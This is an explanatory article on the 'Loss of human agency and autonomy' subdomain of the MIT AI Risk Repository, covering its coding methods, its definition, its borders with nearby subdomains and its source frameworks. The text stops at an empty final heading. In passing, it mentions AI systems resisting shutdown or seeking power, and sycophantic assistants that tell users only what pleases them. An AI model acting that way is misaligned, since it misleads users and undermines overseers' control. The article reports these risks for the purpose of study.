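# Loss of human agency and autonomy (subdomain 5.2) in the MIT AI Risk Repository

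## How the MIT AI Risk Repository collects and codes risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of risks from artificial intelligence, with two systems for sorting them. A team led from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released it in August 2024 and has enlarged it three times since. The team gathers published documents that classify AI risks (source frameworks), copies each risk category into the database as an entry, and assigns codes to each entry. One of those codes is subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people handing key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control.

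The project began as a response to inconsistent vocabulary. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, pointed out that "privacy" means one set of harms to some writers on AI risk and a different set to others. Writers also give the same harm several names. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 calls this the jingle-jangle problem, a label from psychology. Of the 43 source frameworks in the repository's first version, only three explicitly defined risk, each in a different way (the effect of uncertainty on objectives, a consequence combined with its likelihood, and hazard times exposure times vulnerability). Nineteen never defined what kind of AI they covered. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which now runs the repository, still describes research on these risks as "fragmented across academic papers, technical reports, and overlapping frameworks".

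### Which documents get in

A document qualifies for the repository if its main purpose is to propose a new framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks that apply across several places and industries. Slattery and colleagues excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and anything not in English, as well as papers about a single sector, tool (their example is the image generator DALL-E) or category of risk. They also excluded papers that only discuss someone else's classification, because they wanted each risk in its original wording.

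The team added the last of these exclusions after registering its review protocol in April 2024, to keep only the most relevant documents. If applied strictly, it would exclude a taxonomy devoted entirely to the ways AI can erode human autonomy, and every document that supplies entries to 5.2 does cover at least three other subdomains. But the team has not been very strict. Among the 74 documents in the 2026 version, a 2023 paper by Coghlan has entries only under environmental harm, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, has entries only under multi-agent risks.

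For the first version, the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024. Together with experts' suggestions, this produced 17,288 unique records. Two team members screened them with ASReview, software that learns from each accept-or-reject decision and moves the records most likely to be relevant up the queue. They stopped when, among other conditions, 50 records in a row were irrelevant. By then they had screened 7,945 records, and they left the other 9,343 unread. The software had placed one of four papers that the team already knew it wanted several thousand places down the queue, but after a switch to a different model, the paper appeared within the first two records. The team then read 91 full texts and kept 43 documents, of which 21 came from the search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts.

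### From a document to an entry

One of the 43 is *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It contains a subcategory named "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". A member of the repository team copies that name into a spreadsheet, along with the paper's description of it, the page number and the broader category it belongs to, without rephrasing anything at this stage. Slattery and colleagues took this principle of staying close to the source from grounded theory, a tradition in qualitative research that builds its categories up from the material. They apply it again when they assign codes.

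Broad categories and narrow subcategories both become entries, and two frameworks that list the same risk produce two entries. Weidinger and colleagues are in the database three times over, with related taxonomies from 2021, 2022 and 2023. So the headline totals count listings of risks, and the number of distinct risks must be a good deal smaller. (The law firm Burges Salmon, in Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, wrote of 1,612 "unique risk entries" after an update in 2025. That is fair if "unique" describes the rows of the spreadsheet.)

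### The two taxonomies

A reviewer then codes the entry twice, once for the type of hazard or harm and once for its cause. Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies because the source frameworks were of two kinds, and they found no good way to map one kind onto the other. Some frameworks sort risks by how, when or why they arise, with categories like "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others sort them by what goes wrong, with categories like "Misuse".

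The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Each domain has subdomains, and Domain 5, human-computer interaction, has two: 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", and 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy". The entry about leaking sensitive information belongs in subdomain 2.1, on compromised privacy, whose title uses nearly the same words as the entry.

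The Causal Taxonomy has three variables, each with two named levels and a level called Other.

Entity records who or what the source presents as the main cause of the risk. The level is AI if the risk comes from a decision or action by an AI system, Human if it comes from one by people, such as choosing poor training data, and Other if the cause is something else or is ambiguous. Slattery and colleagues illustrate an ambiguous cause with a sentence about threats from the complicated software toolchain behind language models, which either a human or an AI could exploit.

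The repository codes a risk's intent as Intentional when the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, Unintentional when it is an unexpected outcome, and Other when the source does not make this clear. A harm can therefore count as intentional even if nobody wanted it, as long as whoever was pursuing the goal expected it.

The team codes the timing of each risk as Pre-deployment, Post-deployment or Other. They took this distinction from a framework that didn't define deployment, so they defined it as the point when end users, not just developers, are using the product. Generative models' consumption of electricity and water falls under Other because it happens both before and after deployment.

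The two taxonomies are independent, as the privacy example shows. If a source describes a released chatbot that accidentally repeats someone's medical records from its training data, the risk is AI, Unintentional, Post-deployment under the definitions. If it describes an attacker who extracts the same records with carefully written prompts, the risk becomes Human, Intentional, Post-deployment, but the subdomain is still 2.1.

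### Where the categories came from

Slattery and colleagues adapted both taxonomies from published frameworks using best-fit framework synthesis, a review method that Carroll and colleagues set out in 2011 and 2013. Reviewers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and try to code all their material against it. They then look for themes in the material that doesn't fit and revise the framework to include them, by rewording a category, adding one or rearranging the structure. They repeat the coding and revision until the material fits.

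The team developed the Causal Taxonomy from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which they chose because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. Yampolskiy classified dangerous AI by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. Causes were either external (on purpose, by mistake, or from the environment) or internal (the system became dangerous independently). The cause variable combines who or what caused the danger with whether it was intentional. After three rounds of revision, the team had separate variables for entity and intent.

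The team started the Domain Taxonomy from the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas of risk. The risks that most often didn't fit concerned AI system safety and failures, security vulnerabilities, and competition between developers or other governance failures. Much of the difference between the original six areas and the current seven domains comes from adding these risks.

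The method is quick, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework shapes how the reviewers see everything else. Domain 5, for example, takes its name from the fifth area in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, "Human-computer interaction Harms", which they drew up for language models. Their three taxonomies have entries under 5.1 but none under 5.2, which may be part of why some of 5.2's contents look odd next to the word "interaction".

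### Rules for awkward cases

Three of the repository's authors coded the first version. A single reviewer coded each entry and consulted the team where that seemed useful. The reviewer had to code the risk as presented in the source, without guessing at the intended meaning. The drawback is that a vague sentence in a source framework stays vague in the database.

Many risks fit more than one category, and the two taxonomies handle them differently. In the Causal Taxonomy, reviewers code a risk as Other if it fits both named levels of a variable, so anyone using the data can at least see that the risk was mixed or unclear. The Domain Taxonomy has no such level. Reviewers put a risk that spans several subdomains into the single most relevant one, and the codes don't show which others it fit. For example, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious actors, but it gets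 only one code.

Slattery and colleagues say that the domains are not mutually exclusive, which is a little awkward because they criticise earlier taxonomies for the same thing. Some overlap is probably unavoidable because the harms are so closely connected, but it means that the number of entries under a subdomain depends partly on close decisions about where to place them. This especially affects 5.2, because the definitions of 5.1 and 3.1 (false or misleading information) also mention damage to autonomy. Some entries are also coded with a domain but no subdomain.

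### Size and versions

The repository more than doubled between the first version and the one in *Patterns*.

| Date | Documents | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (Version 1) | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| December 2024 (Version 2) | 56 | about 300 added | 23 |
| April 2025 (Version 3) | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 (Version 4) | 74 | over 1,700 | 24 |
| March 2026 (paper in *Patterns*) | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

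The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) listed 23 subdomains. The update that Burges Salmon summarised added a 24th, multi-agent risks (7.6), which covers what can go wrong when AI systems interact with one another. The dates and the numbers of added documents come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Its figures for added entries are best treated as approximate, because they sum to about 1,870, well above the total of 1,725, and the same page gives the total as over 1,700 in one place and over 1,600 in another.

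Not every entry has codes. In the first version, the team coded 668 of the 777 entries by cause. Another 65 had too little information to code, and the team discarded 43 that did not meet its definition of risk (these figures add up to 776, not 777). In the March 2026 version, 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%) have a domain code and 1,480 (86%) have causal codes.

There seems to be no newer version. The repository's home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gave the same 74 frameworks and 24 subdomains in June 2026, and an August 2026 index of the site lists no repository update after December 2025. The initiative has worked on companion projects instead. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, presented a tool for exploring the initiative's datasets together. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*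 describes a separate database of 2,206 measures against AI risks.

### Limits the authors admit

Slattery and colleagues did check their agreement with one another when they were choosing documents. Two screeners judged the same 23 records separately and agreed on 21, and they agreed on every one of the full texts that both of them read. The coding has no equivalent. The authors acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether people outside the team, given the same entries and definitions, would assign the same codes. For a sharply worded entry this hardly matters. For one that could go under 5.1 or 5.2 it matters a lot, because one reviewer's judgement may have settled the question. (For the newer database of mitigations, the initiative had language models help with the coding and checked the results against human reviewers.)

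The other acknowledged gap is that the repository has no data on how likely or severe any risk is. A subdomain has many entries when frameworks list it often, which may be because it is dangerous, because it is fashionable, or because earlier frameworks included it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative directs readers to a separate survey of experts for a ranking of risks, and to its incident tracker for harms that people have reported.

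## What the definition of subdomain 5.2 says and where it ends

Slattery and colleagues include two kinds of event in subdomain 5.2: "Delegating by humans of key decisions to AI systems", and AI systems making decisions "that diminish human control and autonomy". They say that people may then feel disempowered, lose "the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory", or become "cognitively enfeebled", which roughly means getting worse at thinking because they do less of it.

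### Two routes and three outcomes

Suppose a company buys software to choose which job applicants to interview. The manager who used to choose has delegated a key decision, which is the first route. The applicants delegated nothing, but an AI system now makes a decision about them that they have no say in, which is the second. A source framework can describe this event from either position, and which one it uses probably affects whether the entry gets a human or an AI cause.

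Only the word "key" limits the first route, and Slattery and colleagues don't explain what it means. A doctor who lets a more accurate system set a drug dose has delegated a key decision. On a literal reading, this belongs in 5.2 even if the patient does better and the doctor can overrule the system at any time. The second route is circular. It explains a loss of autonomy by decisions that diminish autonomy, so it only helps readers who already have some idea of what autonomy is.

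A case can fit the definition without any of the three outcomes, because the routes only "potentially" lead to them. The outcomes also differ in kind. Enfeeblement is a loss of ability, which a researcher could measure by giving people the same problems before and after a year of using AI. Feeling disempowered is a state of mind, which may not match how much power a person has actually lost. Whether a life is fulfilling depends on what the person wanted from it, so an outside measurement can't settle it.

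### How the wording has changed

The 2024 paper gives the definition twice, with slightly different wording. The main text covers both routes and their outcomes in one sentence, introducing the outcomes with "potentially leading to". That sentence could be read pedantically to mean that the outcomes follow only from decisions made by AI systems. The summary at the front rules out this reading because it puts the outcomes in a separate sentence that begins "Both can potentially lead to".

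By June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website had a smoother version of the definition, which starts with "Humans delegating key decisions" and is again a single sentence. The routes and outcomes are the same in all three versions, so the rewording would not move any risk into or out of 5.2.

### The long description

The repository also describes each subdomain in a paragraph. According to the one for 5.2, people will want to delegate decisions and actions to AI systems as these become more capable, which can be worthwhile because it saves time or money. Delegation becomes a problem when it is "unconstrained or inappropriate", a limit that is missing from the short definition.

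Slattery and colleagues then describe harms to individuals. If AI takes over work that needs creativity and analysis, people practise these skills less and may become worse at critical thinking and solving problems alone. If they rely on AI for everyday choices, such as what to eat and how to spend money, and then for larger ones about careers and relationships, they may lose their sense of free will. AI could also steer someone's life away from what they had hoped for.

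The last part is about organisations, which may hand control to AI systems to cut costs or keep up with competitors. According to the description, if enough of them automate their decisions, especially in ways that outsiders can't understand or challenge, the result will be widespread job losses and a growing sense of helplessness in the population.

This description is noticeably broader than the short definition. It includes choices such as what to have for dinner, which is hardly a key decision, although many such choices together might be important. Nearly all of the description concerns delegation, and the second route appears clearly only in the sentence about AI shaping a person's life. The job losses at the end seem to belong to another subdomain.

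### Where the category came from

The taxonomy that the team started from had nothing like 5.2. Weidinger and colleagues listed four risks under human-computer interaction in 2022. All four concern language models that seem human, and none involves a person handing over a decision. Such a model might reinforce stereotypes by implying that it has a gender or ethnicity. Users might treat it as a person and rely on it too much. Someone might use their trust to obtain private information, and the human-like conversation might make them easier to nudge, deceive or manipulate.

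Alexander Saeri, one of the repository's authors, applied the 2022 taxonomy to a first batch of 100 entries. Some entries fitted one of its broad areas but none of the risks listed there. The team made new subcategories for these entries, and the second draft included one about delegation.

| Stage | Ancestor of 5.1 | Ancestor of 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting taxonomy (2022) | "Anthropomorphizing systems can lead to overreliance and unsafe use" | None |
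| Second draft | "Overreliance on AI, unsafe use, and loss of social connection" | "Delegating essential decisions to AI, causing loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning" |
| Third draft and final version | "Overreliance and unsafe use" | "Loss of human agency and autonomy" |

Saeri then coded another 100 entries, and the team changed several labels and criteria to apply beyond language models producing text. Subdomain 5.2 got its current name in this round.

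The second draft's name described a whole causal chain, in which a person delegates an essential decision and loses skills, autonomy or meaning as a result. The present name mentions only the loss, so it also fits cases where nobody chose to delegate, such as the job applicants. The definition still includes two of the draft's losses as outcomes, but loss of skills is now cognitive enfeeblement, and loss of meaning is now described in terms of a fulfilling life. Autonomy is now in the title. The word "agency" in the title and the feeling of disempowerment in the definition are new.

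The team wrote the short definitions only after Saeri had coded the remaining 577 entries of the first version. Jess Graham, a co-author, wrote the long descriptions using the entries already in each subdomain. So for those first 777 entries, the definition of 5.2 largely summarizes what the subdomain already contained. This helps explain why the definition joins two routes with an "or", and why the long description digresses into unemployment.

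### The border with 5.1

Subdomain 5.1 covers people who anthropomorphise, trust or rely on AI systems and become dependent on them or expect the wrong things from them. Its definition comes close to 5.2 when it ends with a warning that overreliance "can compromise autonomy and weaken social ties". The long descriptions of the two subdomains are even closer, and each contains a sentence that would be hard to assign to the right subdomain on its own. Slattery and colleagues write under 5.1 that an uncontrolled dependence could damage a person's ability to make free and independent decisions, and under 5.2 that people who rely on AI for everyday decisions could lose their sense of free will.

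The repository's only rule for choosing between 5.1 and 5.2 is to pick the single most relevant category. A workable test, which is an interpretation of the two definitions and not part of the repository, is to place a risk in 5.1 if the problem is trust or attachment that the system doesn't merit, and in 5.2 if the problem is a shift in who decides.

One way to tell a 5.2 problem from a 5.1 problem is to ask whether it would remain if the system never made a mistake. A manager who trusts hiring software's scores for a kind of job it can't assess has a 5.1 problem, which would disappear if the software could assess every kind of job. A person whose assistant picks their meals, job and partner has a 5.2 problem, because it would remain even if every pick were excellent. Emotional attachment is an exception that stays in 5.1, even though a flawless companion could still draw someone away from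 other people.

The test fits the main example in 5.1's long description, a person in a mental health crisis who asks an AI for therapy and gets destructive advice. It also fits much of what companies write about overreliance. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the 5.1 definition, including its line about autonomy. Under that definition, it quotes a Microsoft document about misplaced trust, in which users such as doctors accept incorrect outputs, and an SAP policy about attachment, which opposes systems that encourage affection or empathy.

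Experts don't always separate 5.2 from 5.1. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey that experts answer over several rounds, with 272 participants. One comment recorded under 5.1 describes a "gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment" as societies delegate more of their decisions, and warns that this becomes very hard to reverse. This closely matches the first route of 5.2. A single comment is little evidence of how often people mix up the categories, but the study material did include the 5.1 definition.

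### Borders with false information, jobs and misaligned AI

Subdomain 3.1 covers AI systems that inadvertently produce false or misleading information, and its definition also says that the resulting beliefs can undermine people's autonomy. This idea goes back to Weidinger and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that a false belief caused by a language model may threaten personal autonomy. Suppose the hiring software wrongly reports that an applicant has no degree, and the manager therefore rejects the application. This case belongs in 3.1 because the manager still made the decision, but based it on false information. Harms in 5.2 can occur even when the information is accurate.

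The border with 6.2, on inequality and the quality of employment, is less clear because the long description of 5.2 includes some of the same subject matter. Subdomain 6.2 covers automation that removes jobs, makes the remaining ones worse or leaves workers more dependent on their employers. If a company automates hiring and lays off its recruiters, their lost income belongs in 6.2, while applicants' inability to get a person to reconsider a rejection belongs in 5.2. Many entries will mention both kinds of harm, but a mention of unemployment alone doesn't show that anyone has lost the ability to make a decision. The subdomains overlap when work becomes monotonous because AI takes the complex tasks. Slattery and colleagues list this under 6.2, but a worker whose job no longer involves any judgement has also lost agency.

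Subdomain 7.1 covers AI systems that act against human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users. In the more extreme cases, a system resists shutdown or seeks power. The short definition of 5.2 doesn't exclude these cases, since a system that seizes power is making decisions that diminish human control. The distinction therefore has to depend on how people lose control. A risk fits 5.2 if people give control away or if a system takes decisions from some people because its owners want it to, and 7.1 if the system takes control against the wishes of the people who built or use it.

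One entry from a 2023 UK government paper falls on this line. It is reproduced on PromptRiskDB, a third-party website that republishes repository entries with their codes. The entry says that organisations already deploy misaligned AI systems, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content, and that people still give these systems more control because the systems are cheap or work at least as well as human decision-makers. Misalignment would suggest 7.1, but people are giving control away here, and the entry is coded 5.2 with a human cause, which matches the result of the test.

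### Two entries that fit badly

Other entries are harder to assign to a single subdomain. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, Joaquin, Chin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risks from general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The title of one entry, "Overreliance on AI system undermining user autonomy", combines the subjects of 5.1 and 5.2. The entry, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB, says that people may habitually trust an AI's suggestions "without sufficient exercising of human agency". It then describes unjustified trust, dependence, and reliance on the system for tasks outside its expertise, and adds that people who lack confidence or are in distress are more likely to "overtrust".

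Only the habitual acceptance of suggestions is about who decides. The rest is about misplaced trust, so the test would put the entry in 5.1, but it is coded 5.2. This isn't a plain mistake, because the title and the opening both name autonomy or agency as what suffers. A reviewer who codes by the harm will choose 5.2, while one who codes by how the harm comes about will choose 5.1. Slattery and colleagues list the document under both subdomains, so they evidently saw some of its material as belonging to 5.1.

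The second entry is "Disruptions from Outpaced Societal Adaptation", from *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), a policy brief for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. The brief maps nine risks in three groups, and this one is among the systemic risks. According to PromptRiskDB's copy, society may adopt general-purpose AI as an automation tool faster than it can adapt, which could cause problems in the labour market, education and public discourse, as well as mental health problems.

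The entry doesn't mention anyone trusting a system too much or delegating a decision, or an AI system making one. It fits neither route in the definition, yet it is again coded 5.2, and the repository's own listing also puts the brief under 5.2 but not under 5.1 or 6.2. The labour market would point to 6.2, but it is only one disruption among several. Perhaps the reviewer thought that a society unable to keep up has lost control of its own direction. That is reasonable, but Maham and Küspert don't say it in the entry, and the team's rule was to code risks as their sources present them. It seems more likely that no subdomain fit the entry well and 5.2 was the closest.

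These two cases show that an entry can be in 5.2 without describing anyone losing control of a decision. They were hard cases rather than a representative sample, so we can't use them to estimate how much of 5.2 fits its definition.

### Agency and authenticity

Slattery and colleagues don't define "agency" or "autonomy", and in this literature "autonomy" doesn't always refer to people. Gipiškis and colleagues write about the autonomy of users in the entry above, but elsewhere in the same document they argue that risks from AI systems grow with the systems' autonomy.

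*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) draws a distinction that helps clarify the scope of 5.2. Prunkl notes that policy documents share the aim of protecting human autonomy but use the term for different things. Some aim to prevent manipulation and deception, while others aim to keep people in control of decisions. These goals require different measures. For example, rules against covert political targeting don't give the passenger of a driverless car authority over the car.

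Prunkl defines autonomy as a person's effective capacity for self-governance, which has two conditions. Authenticity requires that people's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons are their own rather than the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency requires that people can act on those beliefs and values and have meaningful options to choose from. On Prunkl's account, agency is part of autonomy, so the title of 5.2 lists both autonomy and one of its parts.

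The definition of 5.2 is mostly about agency. One of Prunkl's examples of harm to agency is people losing the competence to make decisions as they routinely outsource more tasks to AI, which matches delegation and enfeeblement in the definition. Another is paternalism, where a system overrides someone's wishes for their own good, which would fit the second route. But 5.2 doesn't cover every harm to agency. Prunkl also includes biased algorithms that keep people from getting health care, and military drones and mass surveillance that restrict basic freedoms. The repository has more specific categories for these under discrimination and malicious use.

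Most harms to authenticity also go elsewhere. Deception by inaccurate output belongs in 3.1, and deliberate manipulation by people has its own subdomains under malicious actors. Adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want whatever is on offer, has no obvious place. Prunkl takes the idea from the philosopher Jon Elster. A recommendation algorithm could cause it by choosing which options someone sees. The long description of 5.2 comes close to covering this when it mentions AI steering a person's life away from their original aspirations. But if the aspirations change to suit the recommendations, the person may report being content and won't feel disempowered. Prunkl therefore argues that establishing whether a system manipulates its users requires asking whether they endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect, because watching their behavior can't settle it.

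In practice the team has included some of this in 5.2. PromptRiskDB reproduces an entry, taken from a 2024 report on AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues, about assistants that heavily influence public opinion and shape social discourse. Such influence threatens authenticity, but the entry describes the damage as a loss of communities' "collective agency, decision-making power and collective self-determination". It also concerns whole communities, whereas the three outcomes in the short definition read more naturally as things that happen to individuals.

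## Which frameworks supplied the risks coded under 5.2

Twenty-five of the 74 documents in the 2026 version of the repository have at least one entry under 5.2, and eleven of them were already in the 2024 version. The table published by Slattery and colleagues shows which subdomains each document covers but not the number of entries, so the counts below come from PromptRiskDB, the third-party copy of the database.

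| Document | First author's affiliation | In 2024 version | Entries under 5.2 | Also under 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meek (2016), *Managing the Ethical and Risk Implications of Rapid Advances in Artificial Intelligence* | University | Yes | 1 | No |
| Wirtz (2020), *The Dark Sides of Artificial Intelligence* | University | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Hogenhout (2021), *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* | United Nations | Yes | 1 | No |
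| Hendrycks (2022), *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* | University | Yes | 1 | No |
| Wirtz (2022), *Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | University | Yes | Not in copy | Yes |
| Kumar (2023), *Ethical Issues in the Development of Artificial Intelligence* | University | Yes | 1 | No |
| Nah (2023), *Generative AI and ChatGPT* | University | Yes | 1 | No |
| Paes (2023), *Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Mitigation Recommendations* | University | Yes | 1 | No |
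| Shelby (2023), *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* | Company | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Solaiman (2023), *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems* | Company | Yes | 1 | No |
| Gabriel (2024), *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | Company | Yes | 7 | Yes |
| Clarke (2022), *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* | University | No | 2 | No |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2023), *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* | Government | No | 2 | No |
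| UK Government Office for Science (2023), *Future Risks of Frontier AI* | Government | No | 1 | Yes |
| Maas (2023), *Advanced AI Governance* | Non-profit | No | 1 | No |
| Maham (2023), *Governing General Purpose AI* | Non-profit | No | 1 | No |
| Abercrombie (2024), *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* | University | No | 3 | Yes |
| Gipiškis (2024), *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* | Non-profit | No | 2 | Yes |
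| TC260, a Chinese standards committee (2024), *AI Safety Governance Framework* | Government | No | 1 | No |
| Zeng (2024), *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* | Company | No | Not in copy | Yes |
| Chin (2025), *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | University | No | 2 | No |
| IBM (2025), *AI Risk Atlas* | Company | No | 1 | Yes |
| Li (2025), *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* | University | No | 3 | Yes |
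| Tse (2025), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | No | 2 | No |
| Uuk (2025), *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Non-profit | No | 3 | Yes |

The counts add up to 42, which is probably a few below the true total. The official share of 3% of 1,506 coded entries would be about 45, and PromptRiskDB lists nothing under 5.2 from Wirtz (2022) or Zeng.

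The 25 documents are also less independent than they appear. Wirtz and Weyerer wrote both Wirtz papers, Chin co-wrote the Gipiškis document, and the UK government published two of the others in the same year. Two of the repository's authors, Uuk and Slattery, helped write *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks*, as did Prunkl. When several of these documents list the same risk, it may be because they share authors.

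### Shares of documents and risks

In 2024, 27% of documents and 4% of risks fell under 5.2. By 2026, its share of documents had risen to 34% and its share of risks had fallen to 3%. Subdomain 5.1 changed similarly, from 24% of documents and 5% of risks to 33% and 4%.

The share of documents rose because 14 of the 31 documents added since the first version have entries under 5.2, compared with 11 of the original 43. The share of risks didn't rise because most of those 14 documents have only one to three such entries each, among many on other subjects. The average document now covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, or a third, so 5.2 is about as widely covered as a typical subdomain.

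All 14 of the added documents came from experts' recommendations rather than a new literature search, and five of them were published in 2022 or 2023, before the team's original search. The rise therefore does not show that researchers have become more worried about autonomy since 2024.

Eleven documents have entries under both 5.1 and 5.2, 14 under 5.2 but not 5.1, and 13 under 5.1 but not 5.2. This is less overlap than one might expect, given how close the two definitions are. Some of the separation must reflect real differences in what people wrote about, but some probably comes from reviewers' choices, as the entry from Nah and colleagues below suggests.

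### Personal autonomy

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google DeepMind, supplied seven entries, by far the most of any framework. It covers assistants that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. The first of these assistants had appeared only in the second half of 2023, and the authors expected them to become more capable quickly. Much of the paper's discussion of harm is therefore about systems that didn't exist yet.

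Two entries from Gabriel and colleagues concern the effects of spending a lot of time with an agreeable machine. In *Disorientation*, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, they write that an assistant that learns a user's preferences could end up saying only what pleases that user, which is known as sycophancy. They note that researchers have observed a related effect in recommender systems. The other entry, *Limiting users’ opportunities for personal development and growth*, is about people who want a companion without the opinions and flaws of another human being. They think assistants optimised for engagement are likely to encourage such "frictionless" relationships.

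Both entries describe a user who encounters less disagreement and so has fewer chances to reconsider an opinion or learn to get on with people. Neither is about delegating a decision, and in Prunkl's terms the loss looks more like a threat to authenticity than to agency.

A third entry, *Sociocultural and Political Harms*, is a much stranger fit. It covers assistants that persuade users to end valuable relationships, misinformation that erases cultural knowledge, deepfake propaganda, unequal access to assistants that concentrates political influence, and echo chambers. Most of these have separate subdomains, including 3.2 (pollution of the information ecosystem), 4.1 (disinformation and influence at scale) and 6.1 (power centralization). The entry doesn't mention agency or autonomy. Gabriel and colleagues placed it in a category called "AI Influence" with an entry on self-actualisation, and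 the reviewer may have kept the two together.

This third entry does have some experimental support. Gabriel and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models swayed people's views on assault weapon restrictions, green energy and paid parental leave, and they say the models were as persuasive as humans in many respects. That supports the claim that an assistant could change someone's mind about a policy, but such an experiment can't show whether years of using one would leave a person less able to govern their own life.

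Other documents rely on different kinds of evidence. In Kumar and Singh's entry *Human–AI interaction*, several participants raised AI's influence on human agency and decision-making, and stressed the need to balance its benefits against human control. This is evidence that participants were concerned, but not that anyone has lost control. Shelby and colleagues at Google Research built their taxonomy from a review of existing research, and included loss of agency among the harms that algorithmic systems do to relations between people. Solaiman and colleagues proposed things to evaluate, including a system's effect on trustworthiness and autonomy, so their framework is better read as a list of questions than as a set of findings.

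IBM's *Impact on human agency risk for AI* defines the risk as an effect on people's "ability to make choices and act independently in their best interests", which closely matches the definition of 5.2. But IBM explains the risk entirely through false or misleading content, including content that malicious people create to manipulate others, and its example is a deepfake in an election. A voter fooled by a deepfake still decides how to vote, so by the test in the previous section, this risk would go under misinformation or malicious actors. Presumably it was coded under 5.2 because of IBM's wording about agency.

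Hogenhout's framework for the United Nations is closer to the core of the subdomain. Hogenhout warned that people may feel helpless when a machine makes decisions about them, especially if they can't see how it works or contest the result. The argument is ethical and has little data behind it, but it describes the rejected job applicant's position well.

### Thinking and skills

Nah and colleagues wrote in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, that it gives one specific answer to each prompt, whereas a search engine gives several sources that the user has to judge between. They said that ChatGPT saves people time, but that people get into the habit of accepting its answers without checking them and may lose some of their creativity, critical thinking and problem-solving skills. PromptRiskDB reproduces the passage.

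The comparison with search is good because it identifies the step that disappears. It is slightly dated, since chatbots now often search the web and link to several pages, although users can easily ignore the links. Nah and colleagues cite another 2023 paper for the loss of skills and report no measurements of their own. To establish such a loss, a researcher would have to follow the same people over time, or at least compare heavy users with similar people who don't use AI.

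This entry, like the Gipiškis entry on overreliance, could have gone under 5.1 because it describes people trusting answers too readily. The team coded it under 5.2, and the document has no entries under 5.1.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give a different reason why people might lose skills. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, they list "enfeeblement" among speculative hazards. If AI can do most work faster and more cheaply, people have less reason to acquire knowledge in the first place. Such people would never learn to think through a problem, unlike those Nah and colleagues describe, who can do it but have stopped bothering. A chatbot that prompts its users to check its answers might help people who have got out of the habit of thinking for themselves, but it would do nothing for a student who sees no point in studying.

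The definition's phrase "cognitively enfeebled" is close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's term. Their version is more worrying because it could affect a whole generation, but researchers are also further from being able to test it.

### Handover by organisations and society

Hendrycks and Mazeika also explain most clearly why organisations might give up control voluntarily. As everything speeds up, an organisation that insists on human decisions falls behind its competitors. Each handover can make sense for the organisation that makes it, even if nobody wanted the overall result. The UK government entry on handing control to misaligned systems adds that organisations hand over control despite known failures.

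Chin describes a similar process that works through the labour market. In PromptRiskDB's copy of *Gradual loss of control*, people may welcome AI with general capabilities because it benefits society. As its use spreads, it displaces people from economically viable jobs, and they lose autonomy as a result. Chin offers this as a model of how a risk could unfold and doesn't estimate its likelihood. The last step is the weakest, because losing a job doesn't always mean losing control over one's life. A person with a generous pension, for example, can have a good deal of autonomy without a job. Chin's argument must also assume that people's influence depends on their economic usefulness, which is plausible for workers who can strike but less obvious for voters.

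Even so, the pathway helps make sense of the seemingly out-of-place mention of job losses at the end of the long description of 5.2. PromptRiskDB shows no domain code for this record, although it lists two other entries from Chin under 5.2.

Several more documents in this group deal with society as a whole. Clarke and Whittlestone surveyed long-term changes that AI could bring to science, cooperation, power, epistemics and values, and two of their entries are under 5.2. Uuk and colleagues classified systemic risks, and three of their entries are here. The brief by Maham and Küspert is also in this group, and its entry is about a society that can't adapt fast enough.

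### What the long description draws on

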